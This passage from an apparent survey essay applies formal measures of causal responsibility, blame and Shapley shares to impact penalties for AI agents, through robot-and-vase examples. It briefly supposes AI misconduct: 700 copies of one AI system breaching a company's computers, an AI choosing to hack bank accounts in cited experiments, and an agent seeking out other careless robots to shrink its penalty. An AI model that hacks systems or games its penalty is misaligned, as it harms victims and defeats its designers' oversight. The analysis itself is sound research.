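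An agent that acts many times needs an overall degree of responsibility as well as a degree for each action. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies Chockler and Halpern's definitions to the agents in a team whose plan has failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this approach as their baseline and give agent $i$ the largest value of $m/k$, where $m$ is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and $k$ is the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. If a cause consists of three actions and the robot took two of them, the robot's degree is 2/3.

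This has an odd consequence for the assassin with two chances to poison the water. An assassin who would have given up after the first chance has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, but a more determined one who would have tried again has a degree of only 1/2, because the modeller needs a contingency in which the second attempt doesn't happen. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting the agent's own actions towards the size of the contingency, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

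They also object that the baseline looks only at the cause most unfavourable to the agent, although an agent that takes part in many causes may have had more power over the outcome. Their family of formulas averages over every pair of a cause and a contingency:

$$\frac{\sum_c b_c\, m_c / k_c}{\sum_c b_c}.$$

The weights $b_c$ determine how much each pair counts, and $k_c$ leaves out the agent's own actions in the contingency. The designer has to choose the weights, which can differ between agents.

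### What a graded charge does to the robot's incentives

Suppose the designer multiplies the loss of a vase by the robot's degree of responsibility. In the overdetermined version, let the person be careless on a fraction $q$ of visits, whatever the robot does. A careless robot pays for a whole vase when the person is careful and half a vase otherwise, so its average charge is

$$(1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

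The robot does an average harm of $1-q$, and a designer who charges in full for parts of causes charges it 1 every time. The graded charge is, on average, halfway between the two. If the person is careless on nine visits in ten, the robot does an average harm of 0.1 of a vase and its average charge is 0.55. This is better than charging it for a whole vase, but the robot will still take some detours that prevent very little harm.

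In return, the designer gets some deterrence when two robots are both careless. Under a penalty on differences, neither robot gains by becoming careful alone. Under the graded charge, a robot that becomes careful avoids a charge of half a vase, so it will do so if care lowers its reward by less than that. The deterrence weakens as the number of careless robots grows. If care lowers a robot's reward by a tenth of a vase, a careless robot has a reason to become careful when there are five of them, since it would avoid a charge of a fifth of a vase, but not when there are twenty. The deterrence weakens even if no robot plans for it, though an agent that understood the formula could also seek out other careless robots to reduce its own charge.

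Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance in engineering. If a component has degree 1 for a good outcome, its failure alone would prevent that outcome. Low degrees are reassuring in this case, because they mean that other components would do the job if one failed. But when the outcome is bad, low degrees mean that it could have happened in many ways, so a designer has no reason to worry less about it.

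The charges also don't always add up to the loss. The six majority voters have a total degree of 6 at 6–5, and the eleven voters have a total of 11/6 at 11–0. If $n$ parties act and any $m$ of them would have been enough, each has degree $1/(n-m+1)$. Ten careless parties who could each have broken the vase alone are therefore charged for one vase between them, while the two in the joint version are still charged for two, as they were under a penalty on differences.

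Charging both robots in full for the same vase can be the right thing to do. In the joint version, suppose each robot saves time worth 0.6 of a vase by being careless. If both are careless, the vase breaks, although either could have saved it by giving up that 0.6. If each is charged for the whole vase, it is worthwhile for one of them to be careful. If they split the charge, each gains 0.6, loses 0.5 and stays careless.

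Overcharging does cause problems when the damage is part of a worthwhile task. Suppose it takes two robots to break some eggs for an omelette, the omelette is worth 1.5 times as much as the eggs, and the robots share the reward equally. Each then gets a reward of 0.75 but is charged 1 for the eggs, so neither will help. Splitting the charge or giving each robot the full reward would solve this.

### Dividing one loss with the Shapley value

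The Shapley value, the rule for splitting a total that Turner mentioned as a possible answer to his problem, needs a function $v$ that says how much loss occurs when a given group acts as it did and everyone else does not. The parties then join one at a time, and each pays for the loss that its arrival adds. Since the result depends on who joins first, each party's share is its average over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ parties, the share of party $i$ is

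$$\phi_i = \sum_{J \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(J \cup \{i\}) - v(J)\big).$$

In the storeroom, let $v(J)$ be 1 if the vase breaks when only the members of $J$ are careless, and 0 otherwise. In the joint version, $v(J)$ is 1 only when $J$ contains both the robot and the person. Whoever joins last adds the whole loss, and each is last in one of the two orders, so each is charged half a vase. In the overdetermined version, whoever joins first adds the whole loss, so each is again charged half.

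| Version | Original degree (robot, person) | Degree for the 2015 definition (robot, person) | Shapley value (robot, person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Overdetermined | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Preempted | 1, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The Shapley shares always add up to one vase, but they are the same in all three versions. In the joint version either party could have saved the vase by being careful, while in the overdetermined version neither could have done so alone. That difference seems important if the aim is to influence behaviour. In the preempted version the person is charged for half of a vase they never touched, because $v$ depends only on whether the vase ends up broken. In the elections, each voter's share is 1/11 at 11–0, and each majority voter's share is 1/6 at 6–5. The Shapley value seems well suited to splitting a bill among several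 robot owners, but it is less clear that it suits training, where the charge has to make each robot behave well given what the others do.

Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib use the Shapley value in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. If a car brakes, it may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. The cars crash if neither stops. Let $v$ be the probability of a crash when the cars in a group follow their actual plans and the others do their best to prevent it. Suppose neither car brakes. Then

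$$v(\{1,2\}) = 1, \quad v(\{1\}) = 0.6, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.2, \quad v(\varnothing) = 0.12.$$

The last value is the chance that both cars brake and both fail to stop. The shares are

$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12) + \tfrac12(1-0.2) = 0.64$$

for car 1 and

$$\tfrac12(0.2-0.12) + \tfrac12(1-0.6) = 0.24$$

for car 2. They add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Car 1 has the larger share because it has the better brakes, so its failure to use them matters more.

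These shares depend on the cars' plans and the chances of a crash, and they are the same whether or not a crash follows. That makes them useful to an agent deciding what to do. Mu and Najib give each agent the utility

$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda \cdot \text{degree of responsibility},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily responsibility counts. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans from which no agent gains by departing alone.

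The paper's worked equilibrium has car 1 braking with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625, but it isn't reliable because its formulas imply no chance of a crash when neither car brakes. This contradicts the paper's earlier example, and the result changes if one keeps the crash probabilities from that example. In the paper's payoffs, car 1 gets 3 for braking and 2 for driving on, car 2 gets 1 and 3, and a crash subtracts 3 from car 1's payoff and 1 from car 2's. Car 1 then always brakes. Car 2 therefore raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2 by driving on, so its degree of responsibility is 0.08. With $\lambda = 10$, it expects $3 - 0.2 - 0.8 = 2$ from driving on and only $1 - 0.12 = 0.88$ from braking, so it drives on. It would brake only if $\lambda$ were above 24. How careful an agent is when it weighs responsibility against reward thus depends on $\lambda$, which someone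 has to choose.

### Influence that passes through other agents

Degrees and Shapley shares give each agent a single number, but a designer may also want to know how much of an action's effect came from other agents' reactions to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) define a measure of this in *Agent-Specific Effects*. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician may override its recommendations. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient did badly, but would probably have done well if the AI had recommended treatment E. This may be because E is the better treatment, or because recommending E would have led the clinician to step in.

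To separate these possibilities, they compare three versions of events. In the first, the AI recommends E and the modeller records everything the clinician then does. The second is what actually happened, with treatment C. In the third, the AI takes all its actual actions, but the clinician acts as recorded in the first. Any improvement in the third version over the actual outcome is the effect that the AI's choice had through the clinician.

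The researchers tested this in a simulation with eight possible treatments. They took cases in which treatment had failed and looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When trust in the AI was fairly high, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions that met this threshold also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician. Comparing the AI's actual action with a better one would therefore often exaggerate what the AI did by itself.

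An impact penalty could use this to penalize the robot at one rate for its direct effects and at another for its effects through people. Turner had to choose between penalizing the robot in full for people's reactions and exempting them, and a lower rate would be a compromise. It wouldn't solve his harder problem, though, because threatening a person and inspiring one can have equally large effects through that person.

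The parts may also not add up to the whole. Suppose, as in the joint vase example, that the patient would have recovered only if the AI had recommended E and the clinician had also changed the later treatment. Changing either one's actions alone has no effect, although changing both would have saved the patient. The estimates also assume that as each variable's hidden random factor increases, the variable moves only in one direction through some ordering of its values. In a separate test where the researchers knew the correct model, assuming the wrong ordering could make the estimates much less accurate.

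### One agent or many copies

All these formulas need a list of agents, which is hard to draw up when many copies of one AI system act together. Suppose 700 of 1,200 running copies break into a company's computers, and any one of the 700 could have carried out the breach alone. The breach depends on a given copy only if the other 699 hold back, so each copy's degree of responsibility is $1/(699+1) = 1/700$. If the designer instead treats the copies as one agent making one decision, that agent has degree 1.

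The answer also depends on the assumption that one copy would have been enough. If the breach needed all 700 copies, each would have degree 1. If it needed any 350 of them, each would have degree 1/351. In a real attack, the copies might do different jobs, and only a few might be essential.

Using the Shapley value avoids part of the problem. If the 700 copies are the only parties and are interchangeable, each has a share of 1/700, and their shares add up to the whole loss, which is what a single agent would be charged. But how we count the copies matters again when someone else is involved. Suppose a human attacker who could also have carried out the breach alone took part. The human's share is 1/701 if the copies count separately and 1/2 if they count as one agent. The human's degree of responsibility equals this share in both cases.

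For training, there is a good argument for counting the copies as one. If they all run the same policy, changing it changes how every copy behaves. The modeller can represent this by making each copy's action depend on a variable for the policy. If a more cautious policy would have made all 700 hold back, and so prevented the breach, the policy is a but-for cause with degree 1. The copies don't have to behave identically, since the 500 that stayed out could have been running the same policy in different circumstances. Charging each copy separately would instead make the breach worthwhile for any copy that gained more than a seven-hundredth of the damage.

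Counting copies separately makes more sense when different people deploy them or give them different instructions. An operator whose copy stayed out of the attack shouldn't pay for the damage just because that copy shares a policy with the ones that attacked. An investigator deciding which logs to read first also needs to know what each copy did. A designer could use both counts, charging the policy during training and dividing liability for the damage among operators afterwards.

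## Charging by blame: what the agent knew or should have known

Responsibility depends on facts the robot may not know when it acts. If it takes a shortcut past a shelf in the dark, its degree of responsibility for a broken vase depends on whether there was a vase and whether the person was about to bump the shelf too. The robot has to choose its route before it learns either fact. A designer who thinks an agent should be penalized only for what it could foresee can charge it by degree of blame, which the robot can work out before it moves.

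### Expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern represent an agent's beliefs as a set $\mathcal{K}$ of situations it considers possible, with a probability $\Pr$ for each. A situation is a causal model together with a context, so the agent can be unsure how the world works as well as what state it is in. The degree of blame for setting $X$ to $x$ is

$$\sum_{(M,\vec{u}) \in \mathcal{K}} \mathrm{dr}\big((M_{X \leftarrow x}, \vec{u}),\, X = x,\, \varphi\big)\,\Pr(M, \vec{u}),$$

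where $\varphi$ is the outcome and $\mathrm{dr}$ is the degree of responsibility. The probabilities are the ones the agent held before it acted.

For the ten marksmen, only one of whom had live bullets, this sum gives each a degree of blame of 1/10. Responsibility and blame can differ even more if a marksman is mistaken. If he had the live bullets but was certain that he didn't, his responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0. If he was certain that he had them and was wrong, the two numbers are reversed.

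Now suppose the robot is about to be careless in the storeroom and gives the person's carelessness a probability of 0.1. In the overdetermined version, the robot's degree of responsibility is 1 if the person is careful and 1/2 if both are careless. Its degree of blame is therefore

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.95.$$

In the joint version nothing breaks unless the person is careless too, so the degree of blame is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$.

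The robot is charged these amounts as soon as it chooses to be careless, whatever happens next. In the joint version, the charge is a tenth of a vase on every careless visit, including visits on which the vase survives. A charge by degree of responsibility would be nothing on nine visits in ten and a whole vase on the tenth. If the robot's probability is right, the two charges have the same average, so for a robot that learns over many visits, switching from responsibility to blame only makes the charge steadier. The switch matters much more when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

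The result is similar if the designer updates the beliefs after seeing the outcome. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour \$300, so before anyone falls ill, the expected damage from spraying is \$30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is one in three, so the charge would be \$100. But when Joe sprays, the neighbour catches a cold only 30% of the time, so the average charge is also \$30.

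Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, distinguish attributing responsibility after the outcome from anticipating it, which can guide a choice. Their approach doesn't need probabilities. For example, a cleaning robot in a shopping centre considers everything a customer might do to help or hinder it. The robot is responsible for an unemptied bin if another plan would have emptied it, given what the customer did. It has an excuse unless the other plan would have been at least as good whatever the customer did. They show that the plans that minimise responsibility, both with and without excuses, are the ones that minimise regret and that no other plan dominates.

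This is useful to a designer who has no reliable probabilities for what people will do, but it excuses agents very easily. Suppose the storeroom robot also values speed. Carelessness is faster, so it is the better plan whenever the vase would end up the same either way. Since care isn't at least as good in every case, the careless robot always has an excuse.

### Allowing for the cost of care

Degree of blame ignores how much it would have cost the agent to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness that includes this cost. Let $\delta_{a,a',\varphi}$ be how much more likely the agent thinks the outcome is after action $a$ than after an alternative $a'$, or 0 if it is no more likely. Let $c(a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$, and let $N$ be a number larger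 than the cost of any available action. The degree of blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

$$db_N(a, a', \varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value across the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then $\delta$ is 1, but if the cost of doing so is close to $N$, Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0. A larger $N$ gives the cost less weight.

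In the overdetermined storeroom, the robot believes the vase will break with probability 1 if the robot is careless and 0.1 if it is careful, so $\delta = 0.9$. If care takes extra time worth 0.2 of a vase and $N = 1$, $\delta$ is discounted by a factor of 0.8, and the robot's blameworthiness is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Without that discount, blameworthiness is the charge for any difference from inaction, averaged over the robot's beliefs.

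The discount makes sense for judging Bob, but it seems wrong for an impact penalty, because the robot's task reward already falls when it takes longer. Suppose the delay from being careful is as bad as losing 0.8 of a vase. A full penalty of 0.9 for carelessness makes the robot careful, which is right because the expected damage is greater than the delay. The discount reduces the penalty to $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so the robot will be careless. In this example the robot stops being careful once the delay is worse than losing about 0.47 of a vase.

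An agent has a blameworthiness of 0 for an outcome it is certain will happen anyway. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses. They accept that Jones isn't blameworthy for Smith's victory if the army is sure to succeed, though they doubt anyone could be sure of this.

### Groups that could have coordinated

A blameworthiness of 0 is harder to accept when everyone has the same excuse. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, and we can't dismiss their beliefs as unreasonable, because their predictions were correct.

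Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating. Let $\mathcal{E}_1$ be the beliefs about what will happen as things stand, and $\mathcal{E}_2$ the beliefs that would be appropriate after some attempt to coordinate. For a group $G$, the degree of blameworthiness is the largest value, over all feasible attempts, of

$$\delta_{\mathcal{E}_1, \mathcal{E}_2, \varphi} \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(G, \mathcal{E}_2) - c(G, \mathcal{E}_1),\, 0)}{N}.$$

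A group of fishermen has little blameworthiness if they share no common language, because coordinating would be too difficult, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members.

In the main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, but five members vote no and it fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that $n$ members could raise everyone's chance by $5n$ percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of $100n$. If all seven had applied pressure, at a cost of 700, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453. The published figures imply $N = 5{,}000$, so the group's blameworthiness is $0.453 \times (1 - 700/5{,}000) = 0.390$. Her share is 0.073 if changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000, and 0.120 if it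 would have cost only 500.

A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others. Similarly, a careful robot in the storeroom could be charged for a vase that two careless people broke, and it could reduce that charge by pressing people to behave differently. That is close to the clinginess an impact penalty should avoid. The approach seems better suited to a group of robots with the same designer, who may want them to coordinate.

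### Requiring a cause as well as a foreseeable risk

Beckers combines what the agent believed with what it actually caused. Under his 2023 definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome, in the sense of his own definition of causation, and it believed that at least one of these things was true:

- Another action would have made the outcome less likely.
- Another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

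In Beckers's central case, two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Both shots are causes of the death. If each assassin thought the other might not shoot, each could have made the death less likely by holding back, so both are responsible. If each was certain that the other would shoot, neither could have changed the probability of death, so both have a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would then be responsible. Under his second clause, both are responsible, because each could have avoided causing the death without making it any more likely.

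If the first assassin's bullet kills the victim, and the victim's collapse makes the second assassin's bullet miss, only the first assassin can be responsible for the death. The second didn't cause it, but he may still be blameworthy for shooting. A charge by degree of blame would treat his choice the same way whether or not his bullet hit.

An agent has to put avoiding the outcome ahead of avoiding being its cause. In another of Beckers's examples, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. If he turns on his own switch, the explosion becomes certain, but because of the wiring, the probability that his choice causes it falls from 60% to 40%. An impact penalty based only on the chance of being a cause would therefore be lower if he made the explosion certain.

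Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility,

$$d = CS_e + \alpha \cdot \max(0,\, CS_{ac}).$$

$CS_e$ is how much the action raised the probability of the outcome, and $CS_{ac}$ is how much it raised the probability that the agent would cause the outcome. Both use the agent's own beliefs and compare the action with the best alternative, which is the one that makes the outcome least likely. If several alternatives tie, the best is the one that makes the agent least likely to cause the outcome. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of $CS_{ac}$. An agent that doesn't meet the definition of responsibility has degree 0.

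The table compares the three measures for a careless robot that assigns a probability of 0.1 to the person being careless. It uses Chockler and Halpern's original formula for responsibility and leaves out the discount for cost.

| Version | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness | Beckers's degree, if the robot causes the breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.1 | 0.1 | $0.1 + 0.1\alpha$ |
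| Overdetermined | 0.95 | 0.9 | $0.9 + \alpha$ |
| Preempted | 1 | 0.9 | $0.9 + \alpha$ |

If the robot were certain that the person would be careless, its degree under Beckers's definition in the last two versions would be $\alpha$. So $\alpha$ is the penalty for breaking a vase that the robot knew would break anyway. The designer has to choose $\alpha$, and in doing so takes a position in the old disagreement about overdetermination.

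Beckers's degree discounts twice for low probability when it is used as a training penalty. The formula lowers the charge because the harm was unlikely, and the robot is charged only when the harm happens. In the joint version, a careless robot causes a breakage on only one visit in ten, and on that visit it is charged $0.1 + 0.1\alpha$. Its average charge is therefore $0.01 + 0.01\alpha$, although the average harm is 0.1. This problem doesn't arise when judging an agent for one outcome, which is what Beckers wrote the definition to do.

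### What the agent ought to have believed

The main objection to charging by blame is that it excuses ignorance. Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may well be 0. That verdict is humane, but it would be a poor training signal. A robot that is certain a shelf is empty would receive no penalty for knocking it over, however many vases it broke. Charging by blame would therefore never correct the robot's mistake, whereas a charge based on what actually happened would.

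The usual reply is to use the beliefs that the agent ought to have had. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe to drive, and a doctor may prescribe a drug without reading its warnings, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wouldn't use either one's own probabilities to judge him. In Chockler and Halpern's version of the doctor's case, a lawyer argues that the doctor should have known the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had after the test.

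The formulas accept any set of beliefs, so this reply is easy to write into them, but someone still has to supply the beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest "society's epistemic state", meaning what society thinks a reasonable agent would believe, but they leave the choice open, along with the costs and the value of $N$. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories also differ on whether to use the beliefs an agent had before acting, the beliefs it should have had then, or the beliefs it had afterwards.

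A standard of this kind can assign responsibility for an omission that made no difference to the outcome. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider an AI system that makes decisions alone when it is confident and flags the others for a human. If the system makes a wrong decision without flagging it, and the human would also have got it wrong, Qi et al. still hold the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism responsible. They argue that a responsible AI should always consider the possible benefit of asking a human.

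In practice, the designer of an impact penalty sets the standard. In a simulator, the designer could use the true frequencies, such as how often people are careless and how often there are vases on dark shelves. The charge would then equal the robot's average responsibility, and its mistaken beliefs would no longer excuse it. But this standard may be too strict if the robot's sensors can't tell an empty shelf from a full one. It would be fairer to use the beliefs the robot would have had after every check that was worth the effort, such as switching on a light. This would also reduce the robot's incentive to avoid knowledge.

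Outside a simulator, the designer has to guess the frequencies or write down what a reasonable robot would believe. This is the same kind of judgement as deciding what counts as normal, and an error will affect every charge. Still, it seems more manageable than listing human values, because many of the beliefs are about facts that a designer can check.

### How people judge humans and AI systems

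Another possible standard is what people ordinarily think. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people judge AI systems and humans who both contribute to a harm. The first experiment had 50 participants from the UK and the US, and the others had about 160 each. Participants read a short story in which someone's request for money ends with bank accounts being hacked. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the harm, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the result. They also rated how likely the harm would have been without each party.

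In the first experiment, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI chooses to hack accounts. Participants gave the AI an average rating of 80 for causing the harm and the user 42. The second experiment varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI only carried it out, the causation ratings were 82 for the user and 62 for the AI, and the blame ratings were further apart, at 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the AI chose the method, or both the goal and the method, its causation rating was again close to 80 and the user's was about 50.

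These results suggest that intention matters more than position in the chain of events. The AI always acted last, but participants rated the user higher when the user had chosen the crime. Position seemed to matter, though, when the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 and the language model 69.

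Participants also judged humans more severely for the same act. When the third experiment swapped the roles, the AI that ordered the hacking scored about 56 and the human who carried it out scored about 84. An AI that carried out a human's order had scored only 62. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse.

Studying these judgments is useful because courts often rely on common sense about causes, and a company that deploys an agent may want to know whom the public will blame. But Carro and Lagnado present their work as a description of what people think, not what they should think, and all five experiments use variations on one story. There is little reason to base a training penalty on the ratings. The penalty is meant to change what the agent does, and an agent that was penalized less because it was following orders would have less reason to refuse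 a malicious user.

The ratings also change for reasons unrelated to a party's conduct. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. When the user asked only for money, splitting the AI into a language model and a tool cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user made the same request in both stories.

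## How verdicts change with the variables in the model

Formal degrees of responsibility can also change with how a story is divided up, as people's ratings did in the hacking stories. Two models can match on everything that happened, and on what each party's carelessness would have led to, and still give the robot different degrees of responsibility.

The preempted vase is the simplest example. When the model includes $RH$ and $PH$, which represent whose push hits the vase, Chockler and Halpern's original formula gives the robot a degree of responsibility of 1 and the person a degree of 0. The modeller can hold $PH$ at its actual value of 0, so no other variable has to change for the breakage to depend on the robot.

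If the model leaves out $RH$ and $PH$, then $B = \max(R, P)$, as for the overdetermined vase. The breakage then depends on either party only if the modeller changes the other's variable, so both have degree 1/2. This halves the robot's degree of responsibility and makes the person partly responsible for breaking a vase they never touched, although nobody did anything differently.

| Measure | With $RH$ and $PH$ (robot, person) | Without them (robot, person) |
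|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Original degree | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Degree for the 2015 definition | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The but-for test and the Shapley value give the same answers in both models because they depend only on whether the vase breaks for each combination of $R$ and $P$. The two degrees of responsibility also depend on which variables the modeller can hold fixed.

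### Splitting an action or leaving it out

The larger model seems better here, because the smaller one can't express who hit the vase. But adding detail doesn't always help. In the overdetermined version, $B = \max(R, P)$ and the robot's degree is 1/2. Suppose the person bumped the shelf with both elbows, and either bump would have been enough. A modeller who gives each elbow its own variable writes

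$$B = \max(R, P_1, P_2).$$

Two variables must now change before the breakage depends on the robot, so the robot's degree of responsibility falls to 1/3. With $n$ bumps, it would be $1/(n+1)$. If the two elbows could break the vase only together, the equation would be $B = \max(R, \min(P_1, P_2))$. One change would then be enough, and the robot's degree would stay at 1/2.

The robot's degree drops to 1/3 only because the modeller removed $P$. If the model keeps $P = \max(P_1, P_2)$ alongside the variables for the two elbows, a single change to $P$ still cancels all of the person's carelessness, and the robot's degree is 1/2 again. So the robot's degree of responsibility depends on whether the model has one variable that sums up what the other party did. The same choice arose when counting the running copies of one AI system.

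Splitting can also favour the robot if the modeller divides the robot's push into two shoves, each sufficient on its own, because each shove then has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The correction that Triantafyllou and colleagues made for the determined assassin protects against splitting the robot's actions but not the person's.

A modeller can also treat a party's behaviour as an outside factor, which has no equation. A contingency can change only variables that have equations. Suppose the person's carelessness is an outside factor in the example of the overdetermined vase. On a day when both parties are careless, the vase breaks whatever the robot does, and no contingency can alter that, so the robot's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0. A designer who writes variables only for the robot's own actions will get this result, perhaps without intending to.

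Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses this freedom deliberately. In an example from Livengood, Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and neither votes. Jack is a Republican who knows his vote isn't needed, and Jill is a Democrat disgusted with politics. If the model lets each of them vote either way, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory under the 2005 definition. If the modeller treats their party preferences as outside factors, only Jill's abstention is a cause. That seems the better answer, but Halpern calls the method somewhat draconian because it forces the modeller to decide how strong a preference must be before it counts as fixed. He prefers to rank Jack's voting Democrat as abnormal.

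### What makes a model suitable

Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on its purpose. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) say that the modeller chooses the variables, but the world then determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check them. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may point to the bad road as the cause, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up, and a suitable model can support each of these answers.

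Halpern and Hitchcock still think some models are unsuitable. Because a lawyer has to defend the model behind a claim and the other side can attack it, they set out some grounds for attack. One applies to the preempted vase. If two events compete to be the cause, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them actually caused the outcome, and the three-variable model doesn't have one.

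Each variable also needs enough values to distinguish events that have different effects. In one of their examples, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only with a hard push. A variable with two values, for whether the homeowner pushes hard, is enough to explain whether the door opens. If any push at all sets off the burglar alarm, the variable needs three values (no push, an ordinary push and a hard push), because an ordinary push sets off the alarm without opening the door.

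Different variables shouldn't describe logically connected events. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, the modeller could set the first to no and the second to yes, which makes no sense. The values of a single variable should exclude one another. If a modeller replaces $RH$ and $PH$ with one variable that is 1 if the robot's push hits the vase and 0 if the person's does, the model can't represent the possibilities that both pushes hit it or that neither does. No contingency then makes the breakage depend on the robot.

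The variables may also need to distinguish when an event happens. Suppose a careless camper plans a trip in June but will cancel it if the forest burns in May. If he goes, his campfire will burn the forest. If a single variable $F$ represents a forest fire and $C$ represents the trip, the model needs both $C = 1 - F$ and $F = C$, which have no solution. Separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June remove the problem.

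These are good reasons to reject a model, but several models often remain. The overdetermined model with one variable for the person and the model with one for each elbow both pass every test above. Halpern and Hitchcock say that their considerations won't usually single out one choice.

Sometimes the remaining models even have the same equation for the outcome. Weslake's lamp lights if at least two of its three switches are in the same position, or equivalently, if at least one of the three positions (−1, 0 and 1) is empty. With one switch at 1 and the other two at −1, the lamp lights. Halpern shows that the switch at 1 is not a cause of the light if the modeller adds variables for which position holds two switches, but is a cause if the modeller instead adds variables for which position is empty, because this switch helps to leave position 0 empty.

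Halpern thinks each answer is right for its own story about how the lamp works. He accepts that such variables may have no physical counterpart and may only help the modeller structure the story. This makes it difficult to base a penalty on the answer. A camera can record whose push hit the vase, but a recording of the switches' positions can't show which variables to use, because both descriptions of the switches are true.

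### Whether the answer settles as variables are added

Halpern examines whether a sufficiently detailed model would give a final answer, using a way of adding detail that doesn't alter what the old model got right. A model $M'$ is a *conservative extension* of $M$ if it has the same outside factors and keeps all of $M$'s variables, possibly adding more. In every context, each old variable must also take the same value in both models, however the modeller sets the other old variables. The five-variable model of the preempted vase is a conservative extension of the three-variable one.

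Halpern proves that any counterfactual statement about the old variables has the same truth value in both models. So as long as the action and the outcome stay the same, but-for verdicts and penalties for differences from inaction can't change. This is a substantial advantage of these simpler methods.

Adding variables can correct the verdicts of the more complicated definitions. In the loaded-gun case, adding a variable for whether B fires a loaded gun stops the 2001 definition from counting A's loading as a cause of the prisoner's death. Halpern proves more generally that if $X = x$ is a cause of $Y = y$ under the 2001 definition but not under the 2005 one, the model has a conservative extension in which it isn't a cause under the 2001 definition either. But the variables his proof adds can be unnatural, and he notes that people who analyse software often have to use the variables in the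 program's specification.

The same method can deal with the antidote and the locked storeroom, where earlier the only remedy was to say what is normal. For the antidote, the modeller adds a variable for whether it neutralized any poison. For the storeroom, let $G = 1$ if the robot locks the door, $T_1 = 1$ if Ann doesn't try it, and $N = 1$ if nobody gets in. Suppose nobody else comes near. Then $N = \max(T_1, G)$, and the lock is a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the 2015 one. Now add a variable for whether the lock stops Ann:

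$$S_1 = \min(1 - T_1, G), \qquad N = \max(T_1, S_1).$$

The lock stopped nobody on the day, so $S_1 = 0$. The lock is therefore no longer a cause, or part of one, under either definition.

Adding a second possible visitor, Bob, brings the charge back. With $T_2 = 1$ if Bob doesn't try the door, the equation becomes

$$N = \min\big(\max(T_1, S_1),\ \max(T_2, G)\big),$$

and the lock is a cause again under the 2005 definition, and again part of one under the 2015 definition. A variable for whether the lock stops Bob removes it, and so on for every further visitor.

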